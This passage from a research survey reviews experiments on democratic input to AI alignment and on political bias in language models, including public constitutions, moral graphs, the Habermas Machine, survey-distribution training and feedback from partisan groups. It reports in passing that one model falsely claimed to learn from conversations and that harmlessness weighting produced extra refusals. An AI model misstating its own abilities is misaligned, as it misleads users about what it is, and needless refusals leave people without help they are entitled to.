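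These are small differences between single training runs. Training each version several times would show how much two models with the same constitution can differ. The drop for every political group is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refuses more will score lower with all of them.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a legal critique of company-written constitutions, treats the experiment as proof that democratic input works. The experiment does prove that a developer can train a capable model on principles chosen by the public. But the researchers who ran it did not ask people with different politics whether the model treated them fairly, and they had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles.

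### What fills the gaps

The public model might seem to avoid ideology because its constitution leaves out contested matters, and the list of principles partly supports this. The researchers labelled eight of their seed statements "potentially controversial", including ones about marginalised communities, free speech and support for democracy. Only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the finished constitution. Two opposing seed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the opinion groups disagreed. A participant's proposal that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed because it lacked overall support.

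Users can still ask about disputes that the constitution leaves out. A user who asks the public model about a basic income gets an answer shaped by principles that call for balance and facts and warn against "extreme beliefs" and "harmful ideologies". None of these principles defines an extreme belief, so what counts as one depends on the language model that compares answers during training.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this to the work of a judge. When rules and precedents allow more than one decision, the judge must choose on other grounds, such as justice or policy. By this comparison, a constitution containing only what nearly everyone accepts leaves the model the most discretion on the questions that divide people.

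Both models leaned towards liberals on OpinionQA, so removing contested principles did not remove the lean. The models were first trained on the same text and then made helpful with the same human feedback, and either could be the cause. The researchers kept these the same to isolate the effect of the constitution, so the experiment can't show which it was.

The model also has discretion over which questions to treat as factual and which as political. The public model refused opinion questions more often, but it answered questions about some factual controversies that Anthropic's version avoided. When asked whether climate change is real, the public model first responded that it doesn't make such judgements, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real and caused by humans. Anthropic's version only declined to judge. Many users would want the fuller answer,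 but someone has to decide which disputes the evidence has settled, and the principles provide no method for this.

Some principles also conflict. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to improve continuously and became smarter with more data. Anthropic's version correctly said that it doesn't learn from conversations. The false answer fits a principle favouring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement" but breaks several principles about truthfulness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such trade-offs to the model. Two of them wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how often such answers occur.

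### The researchers' own choices

Both accounts of the experiment are unusually transparent about decisions the public did not make. The table lists the decisions most likely to have affected the result, along with their plausible but untested effects.

| Decision | What the researchers did | What another choice could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Admitted only people who had read about and discussed generative AI | A broader sample might have been warier and wanted stricter rules |
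| Moderation | Let one of the two organisations remove statements | Other moderators might have kept proposals about who may use AI |
| Duplicates | Merged ten statements about objectivity into four | Keeping them would have given popular themes more influence |
| Cut-off | Matched the 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution | A lower cut-off would have let in more divisive principles |
| Weights | Gave every principle equal weight | Weighting by consensus would have put honesty above "least jealousy towards humans" |
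| Training questions | Used the same set for both models | Questions suited to the public's principles might have widened the difference |
| Harmlessness data | Reduced its weight after early models gave annoying apologies | The original weight would probably have produced more refusals |

Anthropic calls training both models on the same questions "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those questions. After an early model answered "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful responses, the researchers adjusted the weight on harmlessness data until the models were less irritating. That weight also affects how readily a model refuses, and the researchers attribute the main political difference between the two models to refusals.

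The seed statements may have mattered more than the researchers thought. Huang and colleagues argue that 21 seeds among 275 statements were unlikely to make a material difference, since mainly the first voters would have seen them. But at least nine of the 21 appear in the constitution almost word for word, sometimes merged with similar suggestions from participants. Five of those nine were based on Anthropic's own constitution.

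Some of the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's own is circular. Anthropic cites the public's principle about respecting "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment" as an example of agreement between the two. But the researchers had written that principle, drawing on Anthropic's constitution, and supplied it as a seed statement. Participants approved it, so the agreement is genuine, but it doesn't show that the public would have arrived at the same principle unprompted.

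### The moral graph

The main complaint in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) is that methods such as group-aware consensus, which favour statements with support across groups, tend to select ones that are "vague or vapid". The paper's best example from the public constitution is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Nobody could object to that principle, but it gives a model very little guidance. Another of the paper's examples, a statement that AI should not give advice, was among those the public had rejected.

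They call their alternative a moral graph. In *OpenAI x DFT*, their first report on the OpenAI-funded project, they say they want one model that works for both Republicans and Democrats. They collected values from 500 Americans recruited through Prolific and matched to the population on age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one was about what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

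A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life, or about people they admired, to find a more personal value behind it. It recorded this value on a card as a short list of things to pay attention to. A model following one of these cards might look for more experienced people in the girl's life who could advise her. About 97% of participants got a card.

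To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, then scored the values. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly, so a vote for one value can indirectly support another.

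The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89% thought the position was fair. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises for comparison, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. *OpenAI x DFT* reports that members of both parties trusted the process and that Republicans endorsed their own cards even more strongly than Democrats did.

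These are good results for a process that deals with abortion, but they measure what people thought of the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work. In *OpenAI x DFT*, they predict that satisfaction will fall once a graph has real consequences that some people dislike.

The winning values may also favor one political side. On abortion, "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top as the researchers added more participants' votes. It was the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, and the researchers present its rise as evidence that the method finds expertise. But the same paper gives affirming a person's autonomy as an example of a value behind left-wing abortion policies, and finding older or wiser advisers as an example of one behind right-wing policies. A conservative could reasonably object that the top value is the left's position in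 gentler language. The researchers' evidence that Republicans were satisfied with the process counts against this objection, but Republicans have not yet judged a model's answers based on this value.

GPT-4 may also have influenced the results. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed it to write stories that make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and then asked participants to judge whether it was one. The researchers acknowledge that this could introduce the model's bias and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A good test would be to show some participants an equally persuasive story for the opposite change.

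Like the public constitution, the graph leaves some disputes unresolved. The researchers omitted comparisons when people disagreed about which value was wiser, which happened about 4% of the time, and ignored one small cycle. A model trained on the graph would use its own discretion there. The figure is low partly because the interviews are designed to replace political demands with values that opponents can share. Two people who both want the girl to have wise advisers may still disagree about whether abortion should be legal, and the graph would not include that disagreement.

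### The Habermas Machine

The other two experiments were about how a chatbot should behave, whereas the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, merges people's political opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

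Participants worked in groups of about five, and each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule that near-identical drafts cannot distort. Participants ranked the leading drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised statements.

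In a comparison across 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had received some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

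Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. The gap grew by about 8 points on average, equivalent to a 60–40 split becoming 64–36. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, where people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change.

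The content of the statements matters more than their popularity if a system is meant to serve a minority as well as a majority. The researchers used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Under a majority vote, their weight would be zero. People's own views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

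People on opposing sides of a divisive issue can agree on a text about it, at least in small groups. Those who endorse the text don't always share its view, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that some may approve because they think the process was fair. Both sides approve of balanced answers in a similar way.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine issues, and on five of them opinion moved in a consistent direction:

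| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |

In British politics, the left more often takes the first four positions and the right the fifth. Views on Brexit did not change. The shifts are too mixed to count as a single ideology, and the evidence for the last three shifts in the table was weak. But four of the five shifts were to the left, which would be concerning if the machine had caused them.

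Tessler and colleagues checked for this by calculating how often the machine's statements fell on the "agree" side of a group's middle opinion. They found no statistically reliable link between that frequency and how far the group moved toward agreement. This makes a crude bias less likely, but a subtler one is still possible, because a statement could match the group's middle opinion and still include better arguments for one side.

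The machine produces a statement for each group on each question, and the researchers didn't use these statements to train a general chatbot. A developer who did so would need to check the chatbot's answers across many issues, since fair compromises could still consistently favor certain arguments. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay that discusses the machine, notes that researchers have demonstrated many uses of language models in deliberation but have tested relatively few of them.

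### Keeping the disagreement in the document

Later work has focused on what to do with principles that fail to win broad support. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for publicly funded national models, using Denmark as its example. The paper objects that a constitution that turns a divided public into one settled text has "selected a subset of it and called the selection consensus".

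Under their proposal, each provision has one of three labels. It is settled if deliberation produces no serious objection, and contested if a lasting disagreement remains. It is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave it to be decided in use, for example because the law differs between countries. A contested provision includes a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supports each and why. The same people draft all the versions, so that the minority versions aren't worse written.

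To keep the "contested" label from becoming an excuse to avoid decisions, the proposer must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, is about values rather than facts, and is shared by a recognisable section of the public, not just one person.

Huang and colleagues dropped the two rejected seed statements about individual liberty and the common good, so their model received no guidance on the conflict between them. Under the Danish proposal, both could stay in the constitution if they met the conditions. A model could then describe both positions to the user, follow the main one by default while allowing others, or hand the decision to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to whoever trains and deploys the model. Following the main position by default would bring back majority rule for anyone who didn't change the setting, while the other two options would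 avoid giving users a single official view.

Recording minority versions would also expose a slant in the process, because an auditor could see whether the same part of the public was always in the minority. The auditor couldn't see this in a document containing only the winning versions. Polis data could be checked in a similar way if the organisers publish the rejected statements and the votes on them, as the 2023 researchers did.

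So far the evidence for the Danish procedure comes from a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith members held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. This tests resistance to sabotage, not how the procedure handles lasting disagreement among sincere people. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers attempts to open alignment to the public, concludes that major developers have explored the idea but have not meaningfully adopted it.

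## Experiments that train on the spread of public opinion

The people who wrote the public constitution described how a chatbot should behave, not their views on taxation or abortion. Some researchers instead train models on political opinions, using surveys that record how many people gave each answer. They hope a model that has learned the whole spread of answers won't express a narrow majority's opinion as its own settled view.

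### One survey question, two training targets

Pew Research Center asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education to improve life for future generations. In reply, 54% called it a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% gave it a lower priority, and 4% said the government should not do it. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses this question to illustrate the distribution of answers a model has to match.

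A developer can keep only the most common answer, as though everyone had given it, or keep all four percentages. Either way, training can lower the same quantity, the cross-entropy loss:

−Σ P(a) log Q(a).

Here P(a) is the share of answer a in the training example, and Q(a) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The table shows the loss for three possible models.

| Model's probabilities for the four answers | Loss if the example keeps only the majority answer | Loss if it keeps all four shares |
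|---|---|---|
| 54, 34, 8 and 4% | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| 25% each | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 97, 1, 1 and 1% | 0.03 | 2.13 |

Training on the majority answer favours the model that almost always answers "top priority", while training on the full split favours the model that gives each answer as often as the public does. When the full split is the target, no set of probabilities has a lower loss than the public's own. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

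The difference matters most when opinion is close. Suppose 55% of the public opposes a basic income and 45% supports it. The majority label is "no", and the loss keeps falling until the model says "no" every time. A public split 99 to 1 would produce the same training example, so the model can't learn whether the majority was large or small. With the full split, the loss is lowest when the model gives "no" a probability of 55%, because going higher would increase the loss on the supporters' answers more than it would reduce the loss on the opponents'.

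The minority view can still disappear when the chatbot generates its answers. If the chatbot always gives its most probable answer, which is a common setting, a model that has perfectly learned a 55% to 45% split in favor of "no" will say "no" in every conversation.

### Large survey collections

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared the two training targets directly. They collected 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 groups such as Democrats, Republicans and people without a high-school diploma. Given a question and the name of a group, the model is trained to move its probabilities towards that group's answers. They tested it on about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They are distances of the same kind used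 in OpinionQA's own score, so lower is better.

| Source of the answers | Distance from the survey results |
|---|---|
| A fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 |
| Model trained on the full split | 0.106 |
| Model trained on the majority answer | 0.163 |
| Untrained model, told which group to answer for | 0.173 |
| Every option equally likely | 0.178 |

Training on majority answers barely improved on no training, while training on the full distribution of answers closed almost half of the gap between the untrained model and the fresh sample. Suh and colleagues also tried copying each answer into the training data in proportion to how often people gave it, which did nearly as well (0.107 with 100 copies). So a developer can train on individual votes without losing minority views, as long as nobody first reduces the votes to the majority answer.

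The gains were similar on both sides of politics. Before training, the model was further from Republicans (0.196) than from Democrats (0.172). Training reduced these distances to 0.105 and 0.099. Answers for "very conservative" and "very liberal" people improved about as much, although neither label appeared in the training data. The researchers think the gains were even because every group had the same number of training examples, an approach a developer could copy.

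Training also undid some of the effects of human feedback. The chat version of the same model started at 0.308, much worse than treating every option as equally likely, because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. Training on the full split brought this down to 0.109. The extreme certainty that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's feedback-trained models can therefore be reversed, at least for survey questions.

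More data would help only slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three quarters of the improvement. The researchers estimate that a set 25 times larger, or about 80,000 questions with the same groups, would bring another small model, Mistral-7B, from 0.096 to 0.07. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using country-level results in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. Training clearly beat prompting, but even the best models struggled, especially with new questions.

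Both teams wanted a tool for predicting survey answers, not a chatbot for the public. Training a model to predict Republicans' answers when told to answer as a Republican doesn't determine how it will respond to a user who names no group.

### Survey answers that changed and essays that didn't

Jo's experiment is closer to the situation of a public chatbot, because the model is given only the question and has to match the answers of the whole population. Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model of about a billion parameters, on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA. The trained model's average distance from the survey answers was 0.13 on questions held back for testing, while the original model's was 0.22 across the dataset.

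Much of that improvement may have little to do with opinions. Without training the model, Jo also tried flattening its probabilities, using one setting for all questions. This makes a model less certain without changing which answer it ranks first, and it lowered the distance to 0.17. Reducing the model's confidence alone therefore produced more than half of the gain from training.

The same explanation could account for an otherwise very encouraging result. Jo sorted a larger set of Pew questions into eight topics, including politics, religion, gender and the environment, then trained on one topic at a time and tested on the others. The answers moved closer to the public's in every combination but one. Jo attributes this to links between topics, and the largest gains are consistent with that. For example, training on politics particularly improved answers about trust in institutions. But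 a model that had only learned to give less confident answers would also improve on nearly every topic. Comparing the trained models with a flattened version of the original, topic by topic, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Lower confidence is a drawback when a question has a right answer, as factual questions about medicine or law do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the trained model was less confident and less accurate in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo reports. Jo suspects that training on answer letters impaired the model's handling of letters in general.

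For a chatbot's users, the most important result is that training didn't discernibly change the model's replies to open questions. Jo asked the original and trained models eight such questions, 100 times each, including what they thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Training had adjusted only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. This finding rests on one researcher's reading of the replies from one very small model, so a subtle shift could have escaped notice. Still, a developer could train a model to match the public on 1,000 survey questions, report a large improvement, and release a chatbot that discusses politics the same way as before.

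Even for survey questions, the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters are an imperfect guide to its opinions, because models favour certain positions in a list whatever option appears there. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) therefore had models give interview-style answers in their own words and used another model to sort these into the survey's categories. The sorting agreed only moderately well with an expert's, but this method measures something closer to what users see.

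Matching people's free-form answers is much harder. In a separate test, Jo trained the same small model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people each give a short answer to a prompt such as "Besides books, name something people read." On new questions, the gap between the model's spread of answers and the public's shrank only from about 0.74 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The model also got worse at other writing. It often ended jokes before the punchline, probably because it had learned to keep answers short.

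### A citizens' assembly without citizens

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report what looks like the most direct evidence that training on citizens' values reduces political bias. They argue that language models have consistent preferences between states of the world, that larger models express these preferences more coherently, and that developers should change them deliberately. To demonstrate this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, randomly selected people hear evidence and discuss an issue.

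The researchers began with 373 possible outcomes and paired them into 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is preferable. The wider study's outcomes range from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each question, the researchers used US census data to draw six citizen profiles, each with an age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, played each citizen and cast a vote. The simulated citizens voted separately, without hearing evidence or discussing the question.

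The researchers then trained the smaller model on the full split of votes, using the cross-entropy loss. If four of the six citizens preferred an outcome, the model's target probability for that outcome was two thirds. To preserve the model's other abilities, a further term in the loss kept its internal workings on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

On 2,550 questions held back for testing, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average, so the model had already trained on nearly all the tested outcomes in other pairs. The result shows that it learned the assembly's ranking of a few hundred outcomes, which is easier than learning values that apply to new subjects.

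The score also doesn't measure how well the model represents minority views. Mazeika and colleagues trained the model on the split in votes but scored it against the majority, so a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%. With only six voters, the majority also depends partly on chance. If the underlying public were split 55 to 45, six randomly chosen citizens would tie about 30% of the time and produce the wrong majority about 26% of the time. No model could reach 90.6% if many questions were that close, so the simulated citizens must have been fairly united on most of them.

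The evidence on political bias is a map of policy preferences. The researchers measured how each of several models ranked 150 US policy proposals, on subjects such as healthcare and immigration, and had Llama-3.3-70B rank them while playing more than 30 politicians and party averages. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these rankings differed most, and plotted the rankings on them. The axes have no meaning fixed in advance, but the main one separates left from right. The untrained models cluster on the left. The researchers say that bias is "visibly reduced" after training, but they give no figure for the reduction.

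The map also contains no members of the public, so it can show that the trained model moved relative to a language model's impressions of politicians, but not that it moved closer to Americans' views. Llama-3.3-70B supplied both the target and the landmarks, so errors in its representation of American politics could affect both without being visible on the map.

The census doesn't record party, so the researchers set the political balance of the assembly themselves, assigning each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability. This leaves out independents and ignores how party varies with age, ethnicity and place. A profile of a rancher in Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as one of a professor in Massachusetts. The researchers also told the model not to assume "far left ideologies" when playing a Democrat, and not to assume "moderate ideologies" when playing a Republican,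 probably to offset its own lean to the left. But pulling Democrats towards the centre and pushing Republicans away from it moves the assembly's average to the right, by an amount that depends on how the model interprets the instructions.

In *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models*, Qi, Lyu and Luo (2024) had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, role-play real survey respondents using their recorded traits. It matched the 2020 election vote of 96% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans, but did worse at predicting the votes of people under 30. It was also much less accurate about respondents' opinions on issues such as immigration and gun control, which a person's party predicts much less well than it predicts their vote.

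In the tests by Suh and colleagues, Llama-3-70B, an earlier relative of the model that played the assembly, scored 0.138 when prompted with a group's traits in a question-and-answer format. When asked instead to answer "as if" it belonged to the group, it scored 0.209, which is worse than treating every option as equally likely. The wording of an instruction can therefore matter more than any information about the people. Adding more simulated citizens wouldn't fix this because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a plausible invented persona is not a sampled respondent, and generating many of them doesn't show how common their views are.

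The experiment therefore tests a training method. It shows that about 10,000 examples can move a model's preferences a long way towards a chosen target. The target here was one model's impression of Americans, but a developer could use the same method with real survey answers.

### Many countries, one similar model

Jo's model changed its survey answers but not how it conversed. Survey data can affect conversation if researchers first turn the data into conversations. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. The paper used 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population on age, sex and education. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't.

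In one example, based on a Brazilian woman in her fifties, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred reply advises against it, to protect the worker's job and family. The rejected reply argues for standing with the other workers.

The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested these models with 900 everyday dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate international study that scores societies on nine dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 7. The average error against each country's real profile fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India).

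Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also compared replies without knowing which model wrote them, and judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country's values about 66% of the time. The preference was clear in India and Japan, but the figure for Brazil, 58%, could have been chance. Only the Brazilian version was tested for general knowledge, and it showed no loss. This suggests that the loss in Jo's experiment came from training on answer letters, not from using survey data.

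But the five models remained much more alike than the five countries. On average, a pair of countries differs by 0.494 points across the nine dimensions, while a pair of trained models differed by only 0.089, so about 18% of the variation survived. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept 23%, and a second pass through the data raised this to 30%. Most of the differences disappeared during training. They were present in the training data, since a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the generated replies 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

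The Indian version's average error fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points, the largest relative improvement of the five, but the remaining error is nearly twice the average difference between two countries. Since the trained models ended up only 0.089 points apart, most of the improvement must have come from a shift they all shared, such as giving more weight to hierarchy, rather than from learning what is particular to India.

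These are national values, not party positions, but the same compression would be a serious problem within a country. If a developer trained one version of a model on liberals' answers and another on conservatives', and 18% of the difference between the groups remained, the two versions would express nearly the same outlook. Nobody has shown that political differences shrink by the same amount.

Training barely changed the average error on some values, such as gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues think this may be because the subject touches on safety norms from the model's earlier training. The dataset keeps respondents' views as they are, including the view that men should have more right to a job than women, and a model trained to avoid such statements may not readily learn them. Many people would welcome that, but it means the developer's earlier choices can override the public's answers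 on particular subjects.

### Combining models of several communities

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) keep different outlooks in separate models rather than fitting them all into one. They trained six small community models on news and social media from the left, centre and right. A larger general model uses the community models' output in one of three ways when it answers.

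To cover a range of views, all six models comment on the user's question, and the large model summarises their comments. To adopt a particular perspective, the large model picks the comment that best fits it and bases its answer on that comment. To match a population, it calculates its probability of giving each answer after reading each comment, then averages those probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the public. For example, suppose the left, centre and right make up 40, 20 and 40% of the public. If the model's probability of supporting a basic income is 0.8 after reading the left's comment, 0.5 after the centre's and 0.1 after the right's, the combined probability is 0.46.

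This approach lets developers add a missing community without retraining the large model. On an international opinion survey, combining the models reduced the distance between the AI's answers and each country's by about 15% on average. The reduction was 26% for the United States and 9% for Nigeria, a gap one would expect because the six models were trained mostly on American sources. Adding a model trained on African cultural texts brought the AI's answers closer to those of Nigeria and Kenya.

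Suh and colleagues tested a version of the system on their American survey groups. It was better than ordinary prompting at predicting a group's most common answer, but its distance from the full spread of answers was 0.285, compared with 0.178 for treating all options as equally likely. They used the mode that picks one comment, so they did not test the weighted average. Still, the result shows, as the majority labels did, that a method can get better at predicting the most common answer while getting worse at representing everyone else.

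The weighted average also assumes that each small model represents its community, which is hard to check. Most right-leaning people never write for right-leaning newspapers, so the articles in those papers are not a representative sample of their views. Jo raises this objection and therefore prefers to train on survey answers. Changing the weights cannot correct an unrepresentative model or include a group that has no model of its own.

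The large model has some discretion over what to keep when it summarises. Feng and colleagues checked whether each community's comment appeared anywhere in the final answer. On average, only about half did, and about a third of the answer's sentences contained material from none of the communities. They found no significant bias against the left, centre or right in what the large models left out. A developer using this design would need to repeat that check for each new model, because users see only the summary.

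### What one user receives

A model that gives each answer exactly as often as the public does can have no ideology or express a different one in each conversation, depending on how it samples its answers.

If the model draws each answer separately, its positions are unconnected, so it has no ideology, but its answers would also be inconsistent. A user who asked about a basic income in two separate conversations would get opposite answers about half the time, and one who asked about taxes and then about spending might hear that the government should cut taxes and double spending.

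The model could instead pick one citizen at random at the start of each conversation and answer every question as that person would. Its answers would then be coherent, but each user would get one person's ideology without being told whose it was.

The training data in these experiments don't determine which of the two a developer gets. Jo trained on the public's answers to one question at a time, Suh and colleagues on the combined answers of groups, and Mazeika and colleagues drew new citizens for every question. None of these methods links one person's views on two issues. In a real conversation, a chatbot can also read its earlier answers, so it may stay consistent with whatever it happened to say first. A random answer about a basic income could then influence all its later answers.

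*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes a way to keep a model from giving contradictory answers to the same question. A developer chooses a dimension, such as economic left and right, and sets how often each stance should appear. Another model identifies the prompts that involve that dimension, and training adjusts the mix of stances across all those prompts rather than across repeated answers to one prompt. In two tests on a small Llama model, this brought the mix closer to its target even while the researchers rewarded the model for taking one side on a different dimension.

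Under this method, a model can meet a target of half left and half right if its answers always support a basic income and always oppose a carbon tax. Every user who asks about a basic income gets the same answer. That makes the model more predictable, but, like Grok, it would be balanced only on average.

A model that gives each answer as often as the public does also doesn't show users how common its answer is. On the education question, 1 user in 25 would hear that the government should not increase spending at all, and would have no way of knowing that few people agree.

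A model that has learned how public opinion divides could report that division instead of expressing each opinion in proportion to its support. Jo suggests a use of this kind, in which a Californian voter asks how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure. On education spending, the chatbot would tell every user that 54% of Americans call it a top priority and that 12% would give it a lower priority or oppose it. The chatbot would be presenting political opinions as information, and how it should itself behave would remain a separate choice. This approach requires accurate figures, and the best model that Suh and colleagues trained was still three times as far from the survey results as a fresh sample of respondents would be. For any question that pollsters have already asked, the chatbot would therefore do better to look up the answer.

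## Experiments on feedback from small or one-sided groups

A chatbot has to extend its raters' judgements to subjects they never rated. If most of the raters vote the same way and approve of its answers on taxation, the model might learn only those answers, or it might infer what kind of people the raters are and answer questions about policing as they would. In the second case, it would acquire an ideology from feedback on a single issue. Several teams have tested for this by training models on feedback from one political side, or on one narrow subject, and then asking them about other subjects.

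### Two copies with different audiences

In a companion experiment to *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), which involved 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The researchers were concerned that if each company trains its model on its own users' feedback, the models could drift apart, attract even more one-sided users, and drift further.

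To test the training step, the researchers gave each of two copies of the same model feedback from 50 simulated users per question. For one copy, 90% of the users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans. For the other, the proportions were reversed. The questions were the 500 in OpinionQA's training set that most divided the parties. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and every simulated user preferred the answer that was most popular in their party and rejected the least popular one. The researchers then trained the copies on these choices with direct preference optimisation and tested them on 160 new questions that also divided the parties.

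Averaged over five runs, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, gave different answers to 40.9% of the new questions, compared with 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave the more Democratic answers on average. If the direction were random, the chance of all five runs favouring the expected side would be 1 in 32.

The percentages make the political difference look larger than it was, because they also count changes of answer unrelated to party. The researchers therefore also gave each answer a margin, the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did. In a side experiment, copies of an even smaller Qwen model disagreed on 31.9% of the questions, but the average margin differed by only 5.7 percentage points, or about 18 points on the questions where they disagreed.

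The size of the effect also depends on how intensively the developer trains the model. With one pass through the data instead of two, and smaller adjustments at each step, the copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%. The simulated users were more uniform than real partisans. If 55% of Democrats gave one answer and 45% another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first.

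The most important test for finding an ideology removed a whole area of politics from training. Törnberg and colleagues divided the questions into foreign policy, government and media, economic policy and welfare, and culture and immigration. They left out one area at a time, trained on the rest, and tested only on the missing area. The Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% when the researchers changed the prompt format. The copies also kept at least about two thirds of the difference in margin.

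The other two models were much less consistent. Mistral's copies differed in a stable political direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies disagreed fairly often, but which copy gave the more Democratic answers depended on the subject and the prompt. Some of these tests were also very small, with only eight questions on foreign policy. There is therefore good evidence that one small model can extend a party's outlook to issues it has had no feedback on, but the evidence for the larger models is patchy. The researchers describe the result as a set of associations particular to each model rather than a coherent ideology.

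### Pooling the feedback

A developer could try to stop the drift by mixing the audiences. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on the smallest Qwen model by replacing a growing share of each copy's simulated users with users drawn from the whole OpinionQA population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
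| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each row is a single run, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend is clear. In the last row, the two copies disagree on about six of 160 questions, probably by chance, since both were trained on different random samples from the same population. The main experiment never trained two copies on the same mixture to see how often they would disagree anyway, so this row also serves as a rough version of that control.

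Pooling made the two copies alike, but that doesn't show that they were balanced. Two copies trained on feedback that was 90% Democratic would also agree with each other. If the pool contained 52 Democrats for every 48 Republicans, and everyone preferred their own party's answer, copies that followed the majority would agree perfectly and take the Democratic position on every issue. Online panels often supply skewed samples, which would have the same effect with a larger majority. The researchers write that pooling "shifts the question to whose preferences define the shared target".

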